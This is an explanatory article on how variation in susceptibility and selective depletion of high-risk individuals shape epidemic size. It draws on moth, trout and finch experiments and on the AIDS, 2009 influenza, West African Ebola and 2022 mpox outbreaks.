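Ignoring variation can also distort the estimate of mean susceptibility from an experiment. Suppose susceptibility is exponentially distributed and a dose is large enough to infect 95% of caterpillars with average susceptibility. That dose will infect only 75% of the whole group. An analyst who assumed the caterpillars were identical would estimate the mean at less than half its true value, and would then predict too little spread in a sparse population because R0 would be too low. When R0 is correct, the homogeneous model overestimates outbreak size.

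The experiments and the epidemics gave less consistent estimates of how much caterpillars differ in susceptibility. When Dwyer and colleagues fitted the model directly to four natural epidemics, they got a CV of 0.59, lower than any of the branch estimates. With an R0 of 2, a CV of 0.59 gives a final size of 66%, while the highest branch estimate, 1.60, gives 31%. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate was wide, from 0.81 to 4.94, which corresponds to final sizes from 58% down to 5%. The researchers had mixed eggs from three states to make the wild strain as varied as possible, so caterpillars from a single forest might differ less.

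Elderd and colleagues repeated the measurements with caterpillars from single sites, all at nearly the same stage of development. In 16 of 22 cases, the estimated CV was above 1, so mixing the eggs does not seem to explain the high values. They also tested five populations before and after a population crash, and the risk of infection was generally lower afterwards. Selective depletion would produce this pattern if the survivors passed on some of their resistance. Breeding experiments suggested that they do, although the researchers could not rule out an effect of the mothers' condition.

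Branch experiments still miss some of what happens in a forest. In *An Empirical Test of the Role of Small-Scale Transmission*, Mihaljevic, Polivka and colleagues (2020) studied a similar virus in the Douglas-fir tussock moth. Their branches averaged 0.15 square metres of foliage, while the epidemics occurred in plots of 1 to 10 hectares. A model constrained by the branch results fitted the epidemics well, but the same equations fitted far better without that constraint, and the estimated transmission was then higher than on the branches. Mihaljevic and colleagues suspect that differences in virus strains and tree species across the forest are responsible. Both versions of the model allowed caterpillars to differ in their risk of infection, so the result is not evidence against such variation, but it shows that even a careful measurement of individual risk can give the wrong transmission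 rate for a whole population.

### Vaccinated trout

A vaccine can lower a population's mean susceptibility while raising the CV of susceptibility. Suppose everyone has a susceptibility of 1 and a vaccine lowers the mean to 0.2. A "leaky" vaccine does this by reducing each person's susceptibility to 0.2, so the CV stays at 0. An "all-or-nothing" vaccine fully protects 80% of people and does nothing for the rest, which raises the CV to 2. If R0 was 10 before vaccination, the reproduction number is 2 with either vaccine, and outbreaks grow equally fast at first. The final size is 80% of the population with the leaky vaccine and 16% with the all-or-nothing one.

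Langwig, Wargo and colleagues (2017), in *Vaccine Effects on Heterogeneity in Susceptibility and Implications for Population Health Management*, investigated which kind of protection a vaccine gave young rainbow trout against a virus that causes serious problems on fish farms. They gave some fish the vaccine and others a sham injection. About a month later, they put the fish for an hour in water with one of seven virus concentrations, from zero to 1,000 infectious units per microlitre, using 20 vaccinated and 20 unvaccinated fish at each.

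Infection rose steeply with dose among the unvaccinated fish. A model in which susceptibility followed a gamma distribution with a CV of about 0.8 fitted only slightly better than one in which all the fish were equally susceptible. The curve for vaccinated fish was lower and much flatter, and the equal-susceptibility model fitted it very badly.

Langwig and colleagues modeled the vaccine's effect by multiplying each fish's original susceptibility by a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a beta distribution. The best-fitting distribution had most of its values near 0 and a smaller cluster near 1, so the vaccine protected most fish almost completely and a minority hardly at all. The fitted values imply that vaccination cut mean susceptibility by about 79% and raised the CV from 0.8 to about 2.1, because the standard deviation fell by much less than the mean.

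A second experiment tested whether fish that escaped one infection also tended to escape another. Langwig and colleagues exposed each fish to two equally infectious strains at once, because a first infection would have temporarily protected it against a second. Among 75 vaccinated fish, 48% caught neither strain, 25% caught one and 27% caught both. On average, each strain infected 39% of the fish. If all the fish had been equally susceptible, about 37% would have caught neither strain and 15% would have caught both. An almost all-or-nothing vaccine would produce this excess at both extremes. Among 74 unvaccinated fish, the results were close to those expected if all were equally susceptible.

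Langwig and colleagues then simulated outbreaks among vaccinated fish with an R0 of 2. The virus infected 80% of the fish when the vaccine protected all of them equally, 45% when protection varied as it had in the two-strain experiment, and 36% when protection was strictly all-or-nothing. The variation came from measurements, but the researchers chose the transmission and recovery rates arbitrarily and observed no real outbreak. The simulations show how much the measured variation would matter if the model is right, but they do not test the model.

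### Finches with earlier infections

An earlier infection can have the same effect as an imperfect vaccine. House finches in North America catch *Mycoplasma gallisepticum*, a bacterium that causes severe eye disease. In captivity they usually recover, but they can catch it again. Hawley, Pérez-Umphrey and colleagues (2024), in *Prior exposure to pathogens augments host heterogeneity in susceptibility*, gave wild-caught finches no bacteria, a low dose or a high dose. Five weeks later they exposed the birds to a range of second doses, usually with 10 to 12 birds at each. Their analysis covered 150 birds.

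| First exposure | Mean susceptibility | CV | Simulated epidemic size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 0.90 | 97% |
| Low dose | 0.45 | 1.63 | 34% |
| High dose | 0.19 | 2.51 | 16% |

As in the trout, birds with no earlier protection differed little in susceptibility, and a model that assumed equal susceptibility described them adequately. Susceptibility clearly varied within both groups of previously exposed birds.

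Hawley and colleagues repeated the simulations with every bird at its group's mean susceptibility, to separate the effect of variation from that of the lower mean. The epidemic size rose from 34% to 83% in the low-dose group and from 16% to 73% in the high-dose group. These differences are large but uncertain, because the curves were fitted to data from few birds. The 95% interval for the reduction due to variation ran from 2 to 49 percentage points in the low-dose group and from 1 to 61 in the high-dose group.

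Earlier exposure made birds less susceptible and also made the disease milder, so Hawley and colleagues assumed that fewer previously exposed birds would die in the wild. A bird that survives stays infectious for longer, which partly offsets the effect of its group's lower susceptibility.

### Outbreaks in six flocks

*Infected host competence overshadows heterogeneity in susceptibility in shaping experimental epizootics* (Pérez-Umphrey, Langwig and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction in real outbreaks, using six flocks of 17 finches in outdoor aviaries. In each of three flocks, 14 birds had received a low dose of the bacterium about six weeks earlier. No birds in the other three flocks had been exposed before. To start each outbreak, the researchers infected three previously unexposed birds in every flock, called index birds, with a high dose. They then followed each flock for more than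 two months.

The previously exposed flocks had more infections in total, even though their members were less susceptible on average and varied more in susceptibility. Both differences should have made their outbreaks smaller.

| Earlier exposure of the flock | Days each index bird stayed infected | Other birds infected, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14, 14, 21 | 0 |
| None | 14, 14, 21 | 0 |
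| None | 6, 14, 21 | 3 |
| Low dose | 6, 14, 35 | 3 |
| Low dose | 14, 14, 35 | 10 |
| Low dose | 6, 21, 21 | 2 |

By chance, the two index birds with the longest infections were both in previously exposed flocks, and one of these flocks had by far the largest outbreak. In the statistical analysis, the average length of the index birds' infections helped predict how many others were infected, while earlier exposure alone did not. The only unexposed flock with any spread was an exception to this pattern, since it had the shortest average index infection of the six.

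When three birds start an outbreak among 14 others, differences in how infectious those three are can easily determine the outcome. In a large population, the effect of a few unusually infectious early cases mostly averages out once an outbreak is established, so the finch result does not show that infectivity matters more than susceptibility in a city.

Six flocks were too few to give a decisive answer. Even if earlier exposure had no effect, the three smallest outbreaks would all occur in the exposed flocks one time in 20 by chance. That result would also not have isolated the effect of variation, because earlier exposure lowers mean susceptibility too. The experiment may also have been too short, since in simulations of the same flocks, transmission had not ended by day 67, when the experiment stopped.

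Pérez-Umphrey and colleagues also estimated the CV from the outbreaks themselves. It was 1.79 in the unexposed flocks and 3.53 in the exposed ones, about twice the values from caged birds. The CV was higher in the exposed flocks, as expected, but models with and without variation in susceptibility fitted those flocks about equally well. The model with variation fitted the unexposed flocks better, but it did not include lasting differences in infectivity, so some of the estimated variation in susceptibility may actually be variation in how infectious the index birds were.

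Earlier exposure may also have changed how the birds spread the infection. Most of the infected birds in the exposed flocks had no visible eye disease. Pérez-Umphrey and colleagues suggest that these birds may have kept behaving normally and passed on the bacterium unnoticed, although severe eye disease is known to promote transmission.

### From animals to people

The animal studies give good reason to include variation in susceptibility in models of human outbreaks, but a k measured in moths or trout can't be used to estimate how much people differ in their risk of catching influenza. The moth virus spreads from dead caterpillars on leaves, and the trout came from lines that breeders had selected for disease resistance, which may have made them unusually alike.

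The trout and finch results suggest that variation in susceptibility depends heavily on earlier exposure. If R0 were 2 in all three finch groups, their measured CVs would give final outbreak sizes of 54%, 30% and 16%. A similar pattern in people would make the homogeneous forecast more misleading for a returning infection than for a new one. But people facing a new virus still differ in age, health and contacts, and experiments with controlled doses leave out differences in exposure. The higher CV in the unexposed flocks could reflect such differences, though it is based on only one flock with transmission and two without.

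*The ghost of infections past*, which discusses the finch experiments, argues that accurate forecasts need information on how immunity varies at the start of an epidemic. Blood tests can provide some of it by showing who has antibodies. But to estimate how susceptibility is distributed, a forecaster would also need to know how much a given antibody level lowers a person's risk of infection, which nobody knows in the first weeks of a new virus.

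## What happened when early growth was extrapolated for AIDS, pandemic influenza and Ebola?

AIDS in the United States, influenza in 2009 and Ebola in West Africa all slowed sooner than their early growth suggested. Researchers have proposed the same explanation for all three, that the people at highest risk caught the infection first. The supporting evidence is strongest for AIDS and weakest for Ebola. There is no direct proof for any of the three, because nobody measured how susceptible the remaining uninfected people were as the epidemic went on.

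### AIDS in the United States

AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that spreads mainly through sex and shared needles. By mid-1982 about 700 Americans had developed it, and the total was doubling roughly every six months. At that rate, 19 more doublings would have brought the total to about 380 million by the end of 1991, more than the US population.

Colgate, Stanley and colleagues (1989) found that cumulative cases had followed a cubic curve instead:

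cases = 174.6 × (t − 1981.2)³ + 340

Here t is the date in years. The curve matched the official counts from mid-1982 to early 1987 to within 2%. The doubling time lengthens steadily under cubic growth, and by 1988 it had risen from less than six months to more than two years. The homogeneous SIR model can't explain this, because growth was already slowing when only a few thousand people had AIDS.

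Colgate and colleagues explained this by differences in risk behaviour, such as how often people take new sexual partners. They assumed that the number of people at risk level r falls off as 1/r³, so that very few are at high risk, and that people mostly choose partners with a similar risk level. In this model, the infection grows exponentially within each group at a rate proportional to r, and the time it takes to infect most of the group is proportional to 1/r. It spreads through the highest-risk group first, then the next, in what they called a saturation wave.

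By time t, the wave has reached groups whose risk level is proportional to 1/t. The number of people at or above risk level r is proportional to 1/r², so the number infected grows as t², quadrupling when the time doubles. Data from San Francisco suggested that about 6% of those infected at any given time would develop AIDS each year, starting two years after infection. New AIDS cases per year therefore also grow as t², after a delay, and the running total grows as t³.

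Variation in risk alone does not produce this curve. In Colgate and colleagues' model, early growth was exponential when people chose partners at random, but infections grew as t² when partners' risk levels had to be within a factor of two of each other. AIDS therefore resembles the earlier example of clustered susceptible people more than the two-group city with random mixing, and its earliest growth rate mainly reflected spread in the highest-risk group.

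The cubic curve also did well as a forecast. Extended to the end of 1991, it gives about 220,000 cases. The yearly figures in *AIDS cases and deaths*, a table of national data, add up to about 257,000 adult cases diagnosed by then. But the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) had widened its definition of AIDS in 1987, and Colgate and colleagues estimated that 14% to 20% of cases met only the new definition. Removing that share leaves 205,000 to 221,000 cases.

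Published national forecasts were much more accurate than a simple exponential, partly because most of them came after the slowdown had become visible. Federal officials had predicted 270,000 cases by the end of 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AIDS in U.S.* The later count was close to that. The Los Angeles Times (1987) also reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, forecast 400,000 cases by 1991, and possibly 750,000. The forecast's chief author thought even 400,000 was probably too low. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 13 national forecasts made by September 1988 and concluded that they understated the epidemic. Early exponential growth in the American AIDS epidemic did not last, but it did not badly mislead official forecasters.

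The main rival explanation for the slowdown is that people changed their sexual behaviour. Colgate and colleagues argued that this happened too late to affect the cases they had studied. In their model, people who developed AIDS in early 1988 had caught HIV in late 1983 on average, about when San Francisco's bathhouses closed and safer sex began to spread. By the same calculation, people diagnosed in early 1987, when the fitted data end, had caught it in early 1983.

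Behaviour did change a great deal around that time. *Modeling the incidence of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, which allows for saturation and behaviour change, uses gonorrhoea as an indicator of sexual contact. At one San Francisco clinic, anal and rectal gonorrhoea cases fell from an average of 411 a month in 1979–81 to 59 in 1985. These figures don't show how much of the fall came before 1983, which is what matters for the cubic curve.

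After the mid-1980s, the number of infections seems to have grown much more slowly than the saturation wave predicts. Colgate and colleagues' model gives a total of about 1 million in early 1988, which implies a rise of roughly 870,000 between the start of 1986 and the start of 1990. The CDC estimated that the number of infected Americans rose from 750,000 to 1 million over about the same period. Including those who died of AIDS in between, the rise is about 330,000. Behaviour change is a likely reason for the difference. It would have had little effect on AIDS cases by 1991, because most people diagnosed by then had caught HIV years earlier.

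The saturation wave has some independent support, because the earliest AIDS patients did tend to have the highest-risk behaviour. Under the random-mixing version of the model, most patients would have been average-risk from the start. But the evidence for the 1/r³ pattern came from men attending London clinics for sexually transmitted diseases and from a 1948 survey of American men. If the pattern were 1/r⁴ instead, the same argument would make AIDS cases grow as t⁴. Colgate and colleagues wrote that firm data on sexual behaviour and mixing were "sadly lacking". Early infection of the highest-risk groups is a plausible explanation for the slowdown up to 1987, but nobody has shown that it was the cause.

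### Influenza in 2009

Rose and colleagues used the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic to test forecasts based on early growth. They collected 78 published estimates of R0 from early in the pandemic, with a median of 1.47, and calculated the final sizes they implied. They compared these sizes with the results of 11 studies that used blood tests for antibodies to estimate how many people caught the virus.

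With an R0 of 1.47, the final size is 56% if everyone is equally susceptible, 32% if susceptibility follows a gamma distribution with shape parameter k = 1, and 14% if k = 0.25. The antibody studies agreed better with the two models in which susceptibility varies than with the homogeneous one.

This shows that the homogeneous forecast was too high, but it is only weak evidence of why. Rose and colleagues did not estimate k from influenza data, and they compared the R0 estimates and antibody studies as two groups rather than place by place. They also point out that social distancing would have reduced the final size. Other assumptions can lower the forecast as much as k = 1 does.

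| Assumption | Final size |
|---|---|
| R0 of 1.47, no variation | 56% |
| R0 of 1.47, gamma susceptibility with k = 1 | 32% |
| R0 of 1.47, gamma susceptibility with k = 0.25 | 14% |
| 40% of people already immune, early reproduction number of 1.47 among the rest | 34% |
| R0 of 1.47, no variation, school holidays that prevent all of the overshoot | 32% |
| True R0 of 1.2, no variation | 31% |

Many older people had some immunity to the 2009 pandemic influenza strain because they had been exposed to related strains decades earlier. This variation in susceptibility supports the general argument against the homogeneous model. But blood samples taken before the pandemic could have revealed it, and it doesn't show that people without such immunity also differed widely in susceptibility.

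School holidays interrupt transmission among children. If the virus comes back when term starts, and contacts return to normal, the outbreak can resume until enough people are immune. A temporary break can therefore reduce the overshoot but can't keep the final size below the herd immunity threshold, which is 32% for an R0 of 1.47, so holidays alone could not explain a final size of 14%. With considerable variation in susceptibility (k = 1), the final size is also 32%, so an antibody survey could not distinguish that variation from a perfectly timed holiday.

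Vaccination probably explains less of the gap. The first doses came in the autumn of 2009, months after the virus had spread around the world, so they could prevent only the later infections. Because vaccines also produce antibodies, antibody surveys can overestimate infections and make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

R0 may have been lower than the early estimates (last row of the table). Mercer and colleagues' warning about outbreaks that start in unusually high-transmission groups applies to influenza, which spreads easily in schools. Selective depletion is plausible for the 2009 pandemic, but the comparison can't separate it from these other causes.

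### The Ebola projections of September 2014

Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill with the disease or have died of it. Guinea reported the first cases of the West African epidemic in March 2014, and by the end of August, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 3,685 cases. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) calculated for the CDC that reported cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone.

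They projected that the two countries would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015. They estimated that there were 2.5 true cases for every reported one, which gave a total of 1.4 million. Both figures assumed no additional interventions and no change in community behaviour, such as fewer unsafe burials.

Meltzer and colleagues also published other scenarios. In one, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if 70% of patients were in treatment units or otherwise effectively isolated by late December. In a similar scenario with a slower start, each 30-day delay roughly tripled the peak number of daily cases. They added that it might be better to limit projections to about three months, and that the higher figures would become very unlikely as countries carried out the planned measures.

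The three countries reported 28,610 cases in total, according to Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017), in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*. The fairer comparison is with the projection of 550,000, rather than the often-used 1.4 million, because neither the 550,000 nor the reported total is corrected for under-reporting. That projection was still about 19 times the reported total.

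The Ebola projection estimated what would happen without intervention, but people then intervened. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, describes how the estimates helped persuade the US government to increase its aid. By March 2015 ten countries had given about $2.2 billion. Nobody can observe what would have happened without that aid, so the outcome neither refutes nor confirms the projection. The model's short-range predictions could be tested, and they were within 9% of the reported total 11 days ahead in Liberia and 16 days ahead in Sierra Leone.

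Some forecasts that allowed for better control were also too high. *Modeling the Impact of Interventions on an Epidemic of Ebola* predicted that the epidemic would still be getting worse at the end of 2014, and that more contact tracing and better infection control would not be enough to stop it. Another team forecast 170,000 cases in a single Liberian county in the worst case. Its best case, with much stronger control, was 40,000, which is still more than the whole region eventually reported.

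### Treatment, burials and caution

In *Questions and Answers* (January 2015), CDC attributed its much lower new estimates to more patients in hospital, community care centres, isolation at home, safe burials and major changes in behaviour. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues cite an estimate that isolation and safe burials prevented 9,097 cases between 23 September and 31 October 2014. That number depends on a model of how many cases would otherwise have occurred, so it is not independent evidence of what caused the slowdown.

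The timing in Liberia suggests that international aid was not the first cause of the slowdown. Uekermann, Simonsen and Sneppen (2019), in *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity*, estimated Re week by week and found that it was well above 1 until mid-August 2014 but below 1 by mid-September, shortly before the CDC published its projections. Much of the aid came later. Local treatment units, changes in burial practice and people's own caution could have reduced transmission sooner. By October, Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014), in *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, also saw some evidence of slower growth in Liberia.

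Immunity spread evenly through the population cannot explain the decline, because fewer than 0.2% of people in the three countries were reported as cases. In *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019) estimated that the reproduction number in the Western Area of Sierra Leone, one of the worst-hit places, fell from 2.9 in August 2014 to 0.3 in early February 2015. Only a small fraction of the population there had caught the disease, so either transmission fell or the people who caught Ebola differed greatly from those who didn't.

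### Could a small high-risk group have ended the epidemic?

Uekermann and colleagues tested the second possibility by asking whether differences in exposure could explain the early end with no help from interventions. Their model has the same structure as the two-group city, but with a much smaller high-risk group. For Liberia, the best fit was

Re = 0.6 + 2.0 × (share of the high-risk group still uninfected)

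At the start, each case infects 2.0 people in the high-risk group and 0.6 in the rest of the population. Once 80% of the high-risk group has caught the disease, the effective reproduction number (Re) falls to 1, and if everyone in that group is immune, it is 0.6. The low-risk population is so large that its depletion is negligible in the model.

The model reproduced the total number of cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone and came close in Guinea. The table gives its results.

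| Country | Cases in the model | Size of the high-risk group | Cases in the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 6,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Sierra Leone | 12,000 | 16,000 | 10,500 |
| Guinea | 3,500 | 6,200 | 3,400 |

These totals require the high-risk group to be extraordinarily susceptible. In Liberia, it would contain about one person in 1,700, each with more than 5,000 times the risk of other people. The CV of susceptibility in the whole population would be about 32, compared with a highest estimate of 3.5 in the finch experiments.

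Health workers are the obvious candidates for the high-risk group, since their risk was about 100 times that of the general population. But in Sierra Leone they made up only about 5% of cases. If all cases are equally infectious and people mix at random, making every health worker immune would have lowered the reproduction number by about 5%, for example from 2.5 to 2.4. The group would also have to include many other people, such as relatives who cared for the sick or prepared bodies for burial, but nobody has identified a group of the required size and risk.

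Infections without symptoms could make the high-risk group somewhat larger than the case counts suggest. Uekermann and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of Ebola infections cause no symptoms. Adjusting for these infections does not change the model's other predictions, provided that people without symptoms don't pass on the virus.

Uekermann and colleagues concluded that differences in risk were unlikely to be the full explanation. They favoured the idea that people became more careful once Ebola had reached their own community, noting that transmission within a district often stopped after about 100 days. But they added that this was also long enough for infection to move from higher-risk to lower-risk people locally. Selective depletion may therefore have helped to slow the epidemic, but a good fit to national case counts is only weak evidence that it did.

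### Slow growth within districts

Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2015), in *The Western Africa Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic*, examined districts and counties with at least 100 cases. National totals grew almost exponentially at times, but growth within these smaller areas was slower than exponential. For at least three generations of transmission, or about six weeks, a linear or quadratic curve fitted the cumulative cases in these areas better than an exponential one.

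The national total could keep growing quickly while older local outbreaks slowed, because the virus kept starting new outbreaks in other districts. On average, it reached another district every 10 days in Sierra Leone and every 13 days in Guinea and in Liberia. An analyst who extends the national curve in effect assumes that the virus will keep spreading to new districts at an increasing rate. Forecasters in September could not easily have checked this assumption, because the district data became public only in November 2014, after the main surge.

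Clustered contacts are one explanation for slow local growth. If people were spaced out on a grid and could infect only their nearest neighbours, the infection would spread outwards at a steady speed, so the area it covered would grow as the square of time. People in the middle would still be infectious, but most of their contacts would already have caught the disease. Chowell and colleagues reported in 2017 that more than 70% of transmission in West Africa could be within families and extended families. Patients were often confined to their homes when they were most infectious, so they exposed the same few people repeatedly.

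Clustering can slow an outbreak even if everyone is equally susceptible, because cases run out of nearby people to infect. Selective depletion requires lasting differences in risk. Both could happen at once if the relative who nurses the sick is the first in each family to catch the disease and the others keep their distance. National case counts aren't enough to tell the two apart, but household data might be.

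Behaviour change is the other main explanation. In Guéckédou, the district in Guinea where the epidemic probably began, Ebola spread for about three months before anyone notified the World Health Organization. Growth there was already slower than exponential before interventions began, so an organised response cannot have caused that early slowdown, but residents may have started avoiding sick people on their own. In a 2017 article, Chowell and colleagues suggest that clustering and spontaneous caution both contributed.

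Ebola's slow early growth resembles that of AIDS, and both diseases spread through close contact. In the AIDS model, infection moves from high-risk groups to lower-risk ones, while in the grid model it moves to the nearest neighbours. Infections grow as t² in both models, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve which process is happening.

### How quickly Ebola forecasts lost accuracy

*Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 modelling studies. They included 22 forecasts that assumed no further response measures, and 18 of these were too high. This is partly to be expected, since the response did grow.

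Forecast error rose by 29% for each extra week between the forecast and its target date, so a ten-week forecast had about ten times the error of a one-week forecast. Error fell by 14% for each week later in the epidemic that the forecast was made. It was 90% lower for models that restrained future growth, for example by letting transmission decline over time or by making contacts uneven across space. The number of parameters in a model made no clear difference.

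*Forecasting the 2014 West African Ebola Outbreak*, a review of 26 papers, also found that forecasts less than two months ahead tended to be more accurate than those more than ten weeks ahead. The exceptions were forecasts from simple statistical models that explicitly allowed the rate of spread to decay.

A forecast should also give a realistic range of outcomes. Funk and colleagues found that the stated uncertainty in the weekly forecasts they made during the epidemic in the Western Area of Sierra Leone was about right one or two weeks ahead, but the forecasts became increasingly unreliable after that. *Using digital surveillance tools for near real-time mapping* tested forecasts up to four weeks ahead using online outbreak reports, and the 95% ranges contained only 48.7% of the weekly counts. Those forecasts were not consistently too high or too low, so their ranges were too narrow.

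Chretien and colleagues suggest that restraining growth in a model can help it account for behaviour change, interventions and differences in contact. This would also help it account for selective depletion. A forecaster can therefore improve an Ebola forecast by assuming that growth will slow, without knowing why, but the improvement is not evidence for any particular cause.

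## Did the 2022 mpox outbreak end because its most active members had been infected?

Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, is a viral disease spread by close contact with an infected animal or person. In May 2022 doctors in Europe and North America began finding cases in people who had not travelled to the African countries where the virus usually circulates. Most patients were men who have sex with men, and the virus spread mainly through sex. Cases rose quickly, then began to fall in July and August, before vaccines had reached most of the men at risk.

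Numbers of sexual partners vary enormously, so selective depletion should be unusually strong in an outbreak like this. Early infection of the most active men probably helped end it. But many men also cut down on partners that summer, and infected men isolated sooner. Researchers still disagree about how much each contributed.

### How a few very active men sustained the growth

In *Heavy-tailed sexual contact networks and monkeypox epidemiology in the global outbreak, 2022*, Endo, Murayama and colleagues (2022) explained why mpox could suddenly spread so well. The distribution of sexual partners is heavy-tailed, meaning that most men have few and a handful have a great many.

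Suppose an infectious man has a 10% chance of infecting each partner. To infect more than one person on average, he needs more than ten partners within about two weeks, besides the one who infected him. Very few men have that many, but those who do are the most likely to catch the virus, so they are heavily overrepresented among early cases. Endo and colleagues fitted a transmission model to survey data on partners and found that these few men were enough to sustain growth. They suggested that R0 among men who have sex with men could be well above 1, although earlier mpox outbreaks had shown no such growth.

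### The case for depletion

The same men who speed up early growth soon become immune. *Accumulation of Immunity in Heavy-Tailed Sexual Contact Networks Shapes Mpox Outbreak Sizes* (Murayama, Pearson and colleagues, 2023) calculates how soon their immunity would stop an outbreak if nobody changed their behaviour. The paper rescales British survey data on partners per year to an infectious period of 14 days. In the resulting distribution, about 1% of men have 16 or more partners in that time.

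Their equation appears in the preprint, *Accumulation of immunity in heavy-tailed sexual contact networks shapes monkeypox outbreak sizes* (2022). Let n be a man's number of partners in 14 days, p the chance of infecting each partner, and A the cumulative infection pressure. Then

Re = p × (average of n(n − 1) exp(−nA)) / (average of n)

This is almost the earlier formula for contact activity, but n(n − 1) replaces n² because a man cannot pass the virus back to the partner who infected him.

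| Chance of infecting each partner | R0 | Threshold with the heavy-tailed distribution | Threshold from the homogeneous formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.15% | 55% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 0.43% | 78% |
| 30% | 6.7 | 0.74% | 85% |

The thresholds are percentages of all men who have sex with men. They are so low because infections occur mostly among the few men who sustain the outbreak. These values of R0 imply that an average early case has about 22 further partners in two weeks. If contact activity followed a gamma distribution instead, a threshold of 0.15% with an R0 of 2.2 would require a coefficient of variation of about 16.

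Murayama and colleagues compared these thresholds with real outbreaks. For each country and US state, they fitted a smooth curve to cumulative reported cases and took the peak to be the period when the daily growth rate was within 0.01 of zero. They then divided the cumulative cases at the peak by the estimated number of men who have sex with men. This gave a range for each place, because the peak could have fallen on any of several days.

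Values from 0.15% to 0.47% lay within the ranges of at least half of the 30 countries. For 43 US states, the corresponding values were 0.11% to 0.24%. The model gives peaks of this size if the chance of infecting a partner is about 10% to 20% for the countries and 10% to 15% for the states.

This agreement shows that depletion could have ended the outbreaks, but not that it did. Nobody had a good independent measurement of the chance of infecting a sexual partner, so the model could be adjusted somewhat to match the data. The comparison also assumes that doctors reported most infections. As Murayama and colleagues acknowledge, the peaks would be just as similar if men in different countries had changed their behaviour to a similar extent by then. States where the outbreak started later tended to peak at a lower percentage, perhaps because men there had more warning. Another possible explanation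 is that places with more sexually active populations had earlier and larger outbreaks.

Pekar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Transmission dynamics of the 2022 mpox epidemic in New York City*, made a more detailed case for depletion in one city. Their estimates of Re, from case counts and from virus genomes, began to fall in late June, when the city had given fewer than 1,000 first doses of vaccine, and dropped below 1 between mid-July and about the start of August. By then, doctors had reported mpox in 0.52% to 0.96% of the city's estimated 235,000 men who have sex with men.

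In simulations without behaviour change, the effective reproduction number (Re) fell below 1 at similarly low levels of infection. A model based on British partner data estimated that nearly 40% of the 1% of men with the most sexual partners had been infected by the time the real outbreak began to decline. This estimate did not come from blood tests in New York.

The genomes also showed that the virus entered New York more than 200 times. The earliest arrivals tended to start the largest chains of infection, while many of those after June led to no detectable spread. Depletion would produce this pattern, but so would greater caution. Pekar and colleagues argue that the World Health Organization's declaration of an emergency on 23 July came too late to have caused the decline, but they accept that men in New York had probably begun to change their behaviour earlier.

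### Models that credit both causes

In the Netherlands, cases also began to fall before vaccination started. Xiridou and colleagues, in *The Fading of the Mpox Outbreak*, found that a model without behaviour change reproduced the peak, but the real decline was steeper than the model's. The model fitted better if men had 16% to 18% fewer casual partners in June and 13% to 22% fewer in July, and if infected men stopped having sex twice as quickly. By the time vaccination began, 57% of the most active group in the model had caught mpox. These results suggest that the depletion of susceptible men was enough to make cases start falling, and that behaviour change made them fall faster.

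Gubela, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior change and infection induced immunity led to the decline*, reached a similar conclusion for Berlin. They simulated the city's roughly 60,000 gay men, using survey answers about partners, vaccination and changes in behaviour. In the model, Re fell to 1 in the week of 27 June, about when men's contacts reached their lowest level, roughly half of normal. By the end of the outbreak, mpox had infected 12% of the men overall, 58% of those who had at least two partners in three weeks, and 8% of the rest.

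Gubela and colleagues also fitted a version in which men changed their behaviour only after a diagnosis. Cases still declined over the summer, but the modelled outbreak infected 20% of all men and 80% of the more active group. This version matched the weekly case counts less well. Positive tests for gonorrhoea and chlamydia also fell at Berlin clinics, which is further indirect evidence that behaviour changed.

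### The case for behaviour change

In *Role of behaviour change in controlling the 2022 Paris mpox outbreak*, Maniscalco, Robineau and colleagues (2026) give depletion only a secondary role. They built a network of 10,000 simulated men from a 2015 survey of men's sexual partners and the venues where they met, then scaled the results up to the estimated 65,000 such men in the Paris region. They tested whether vaccinating patients' contacts, immunity from infection or behaviour change could reproduce the region's 1,530 reported cases between 7 May and 31 August.

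In the model's best fit, 49% of men cut their sexual contacts by 93%, starting gradually between 15 June and 20 July. In a 2023 survey, 46% of men in the region reported reducing their number of partners during the outbreak. The close match is good evidence that about half of the men changed their behaviour, but not that they cut their contacts by 93%, which matters just as much for transmission. The survey also recruited volunteers online, who may not have been typical.

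Immunity alone could also reproduce the case curve, but only if 52% of the men had caught mpox by the end of August and doctors had detected only 4% of infections. This is implausible, since estimates from similar countries put detection at 60% to 80%.

In the best-fitting model, 17% of the men with more than 100 contacts a month had been infected by the time the outbreak peaked. The percentages for the most active groups in the other models are far higher, although those groups are defined differently. The 17% estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% range from 0% to 72%, so a large share of this small group could have been infected by then.

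Hvid, Simonsen and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship dynamics and behavioral adaptations in the control of the 2022 mpox*, argue that immunity from infection had little to do with the end of the European outbreak. Two of them, Lone Simonsen and Kim Sneppen, co-wrote the 2023 paper that gave mpox as an example of an outbreak in which superspreaders are depleted early. The newer model includes brief and longer relationships and draws on a large Danish survey of sexual behaviour.

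Their main evidence is the serial interval, the time between the start of symptoms in one patient and in the person that patient infected. It became much shorter during the outbreak, which suggests that infected men were isolating sooner and so had less time to infect others. Hvid and colleagues found that this alone could explain the decline. Other evidence also points to a faster response. In Paris, the average delay between first symptoms and testing fell from 8.7 days in May to 6.3 days in July. Independently, the Dutch model matched the outbreak only if infected men stopped having sex sooner.

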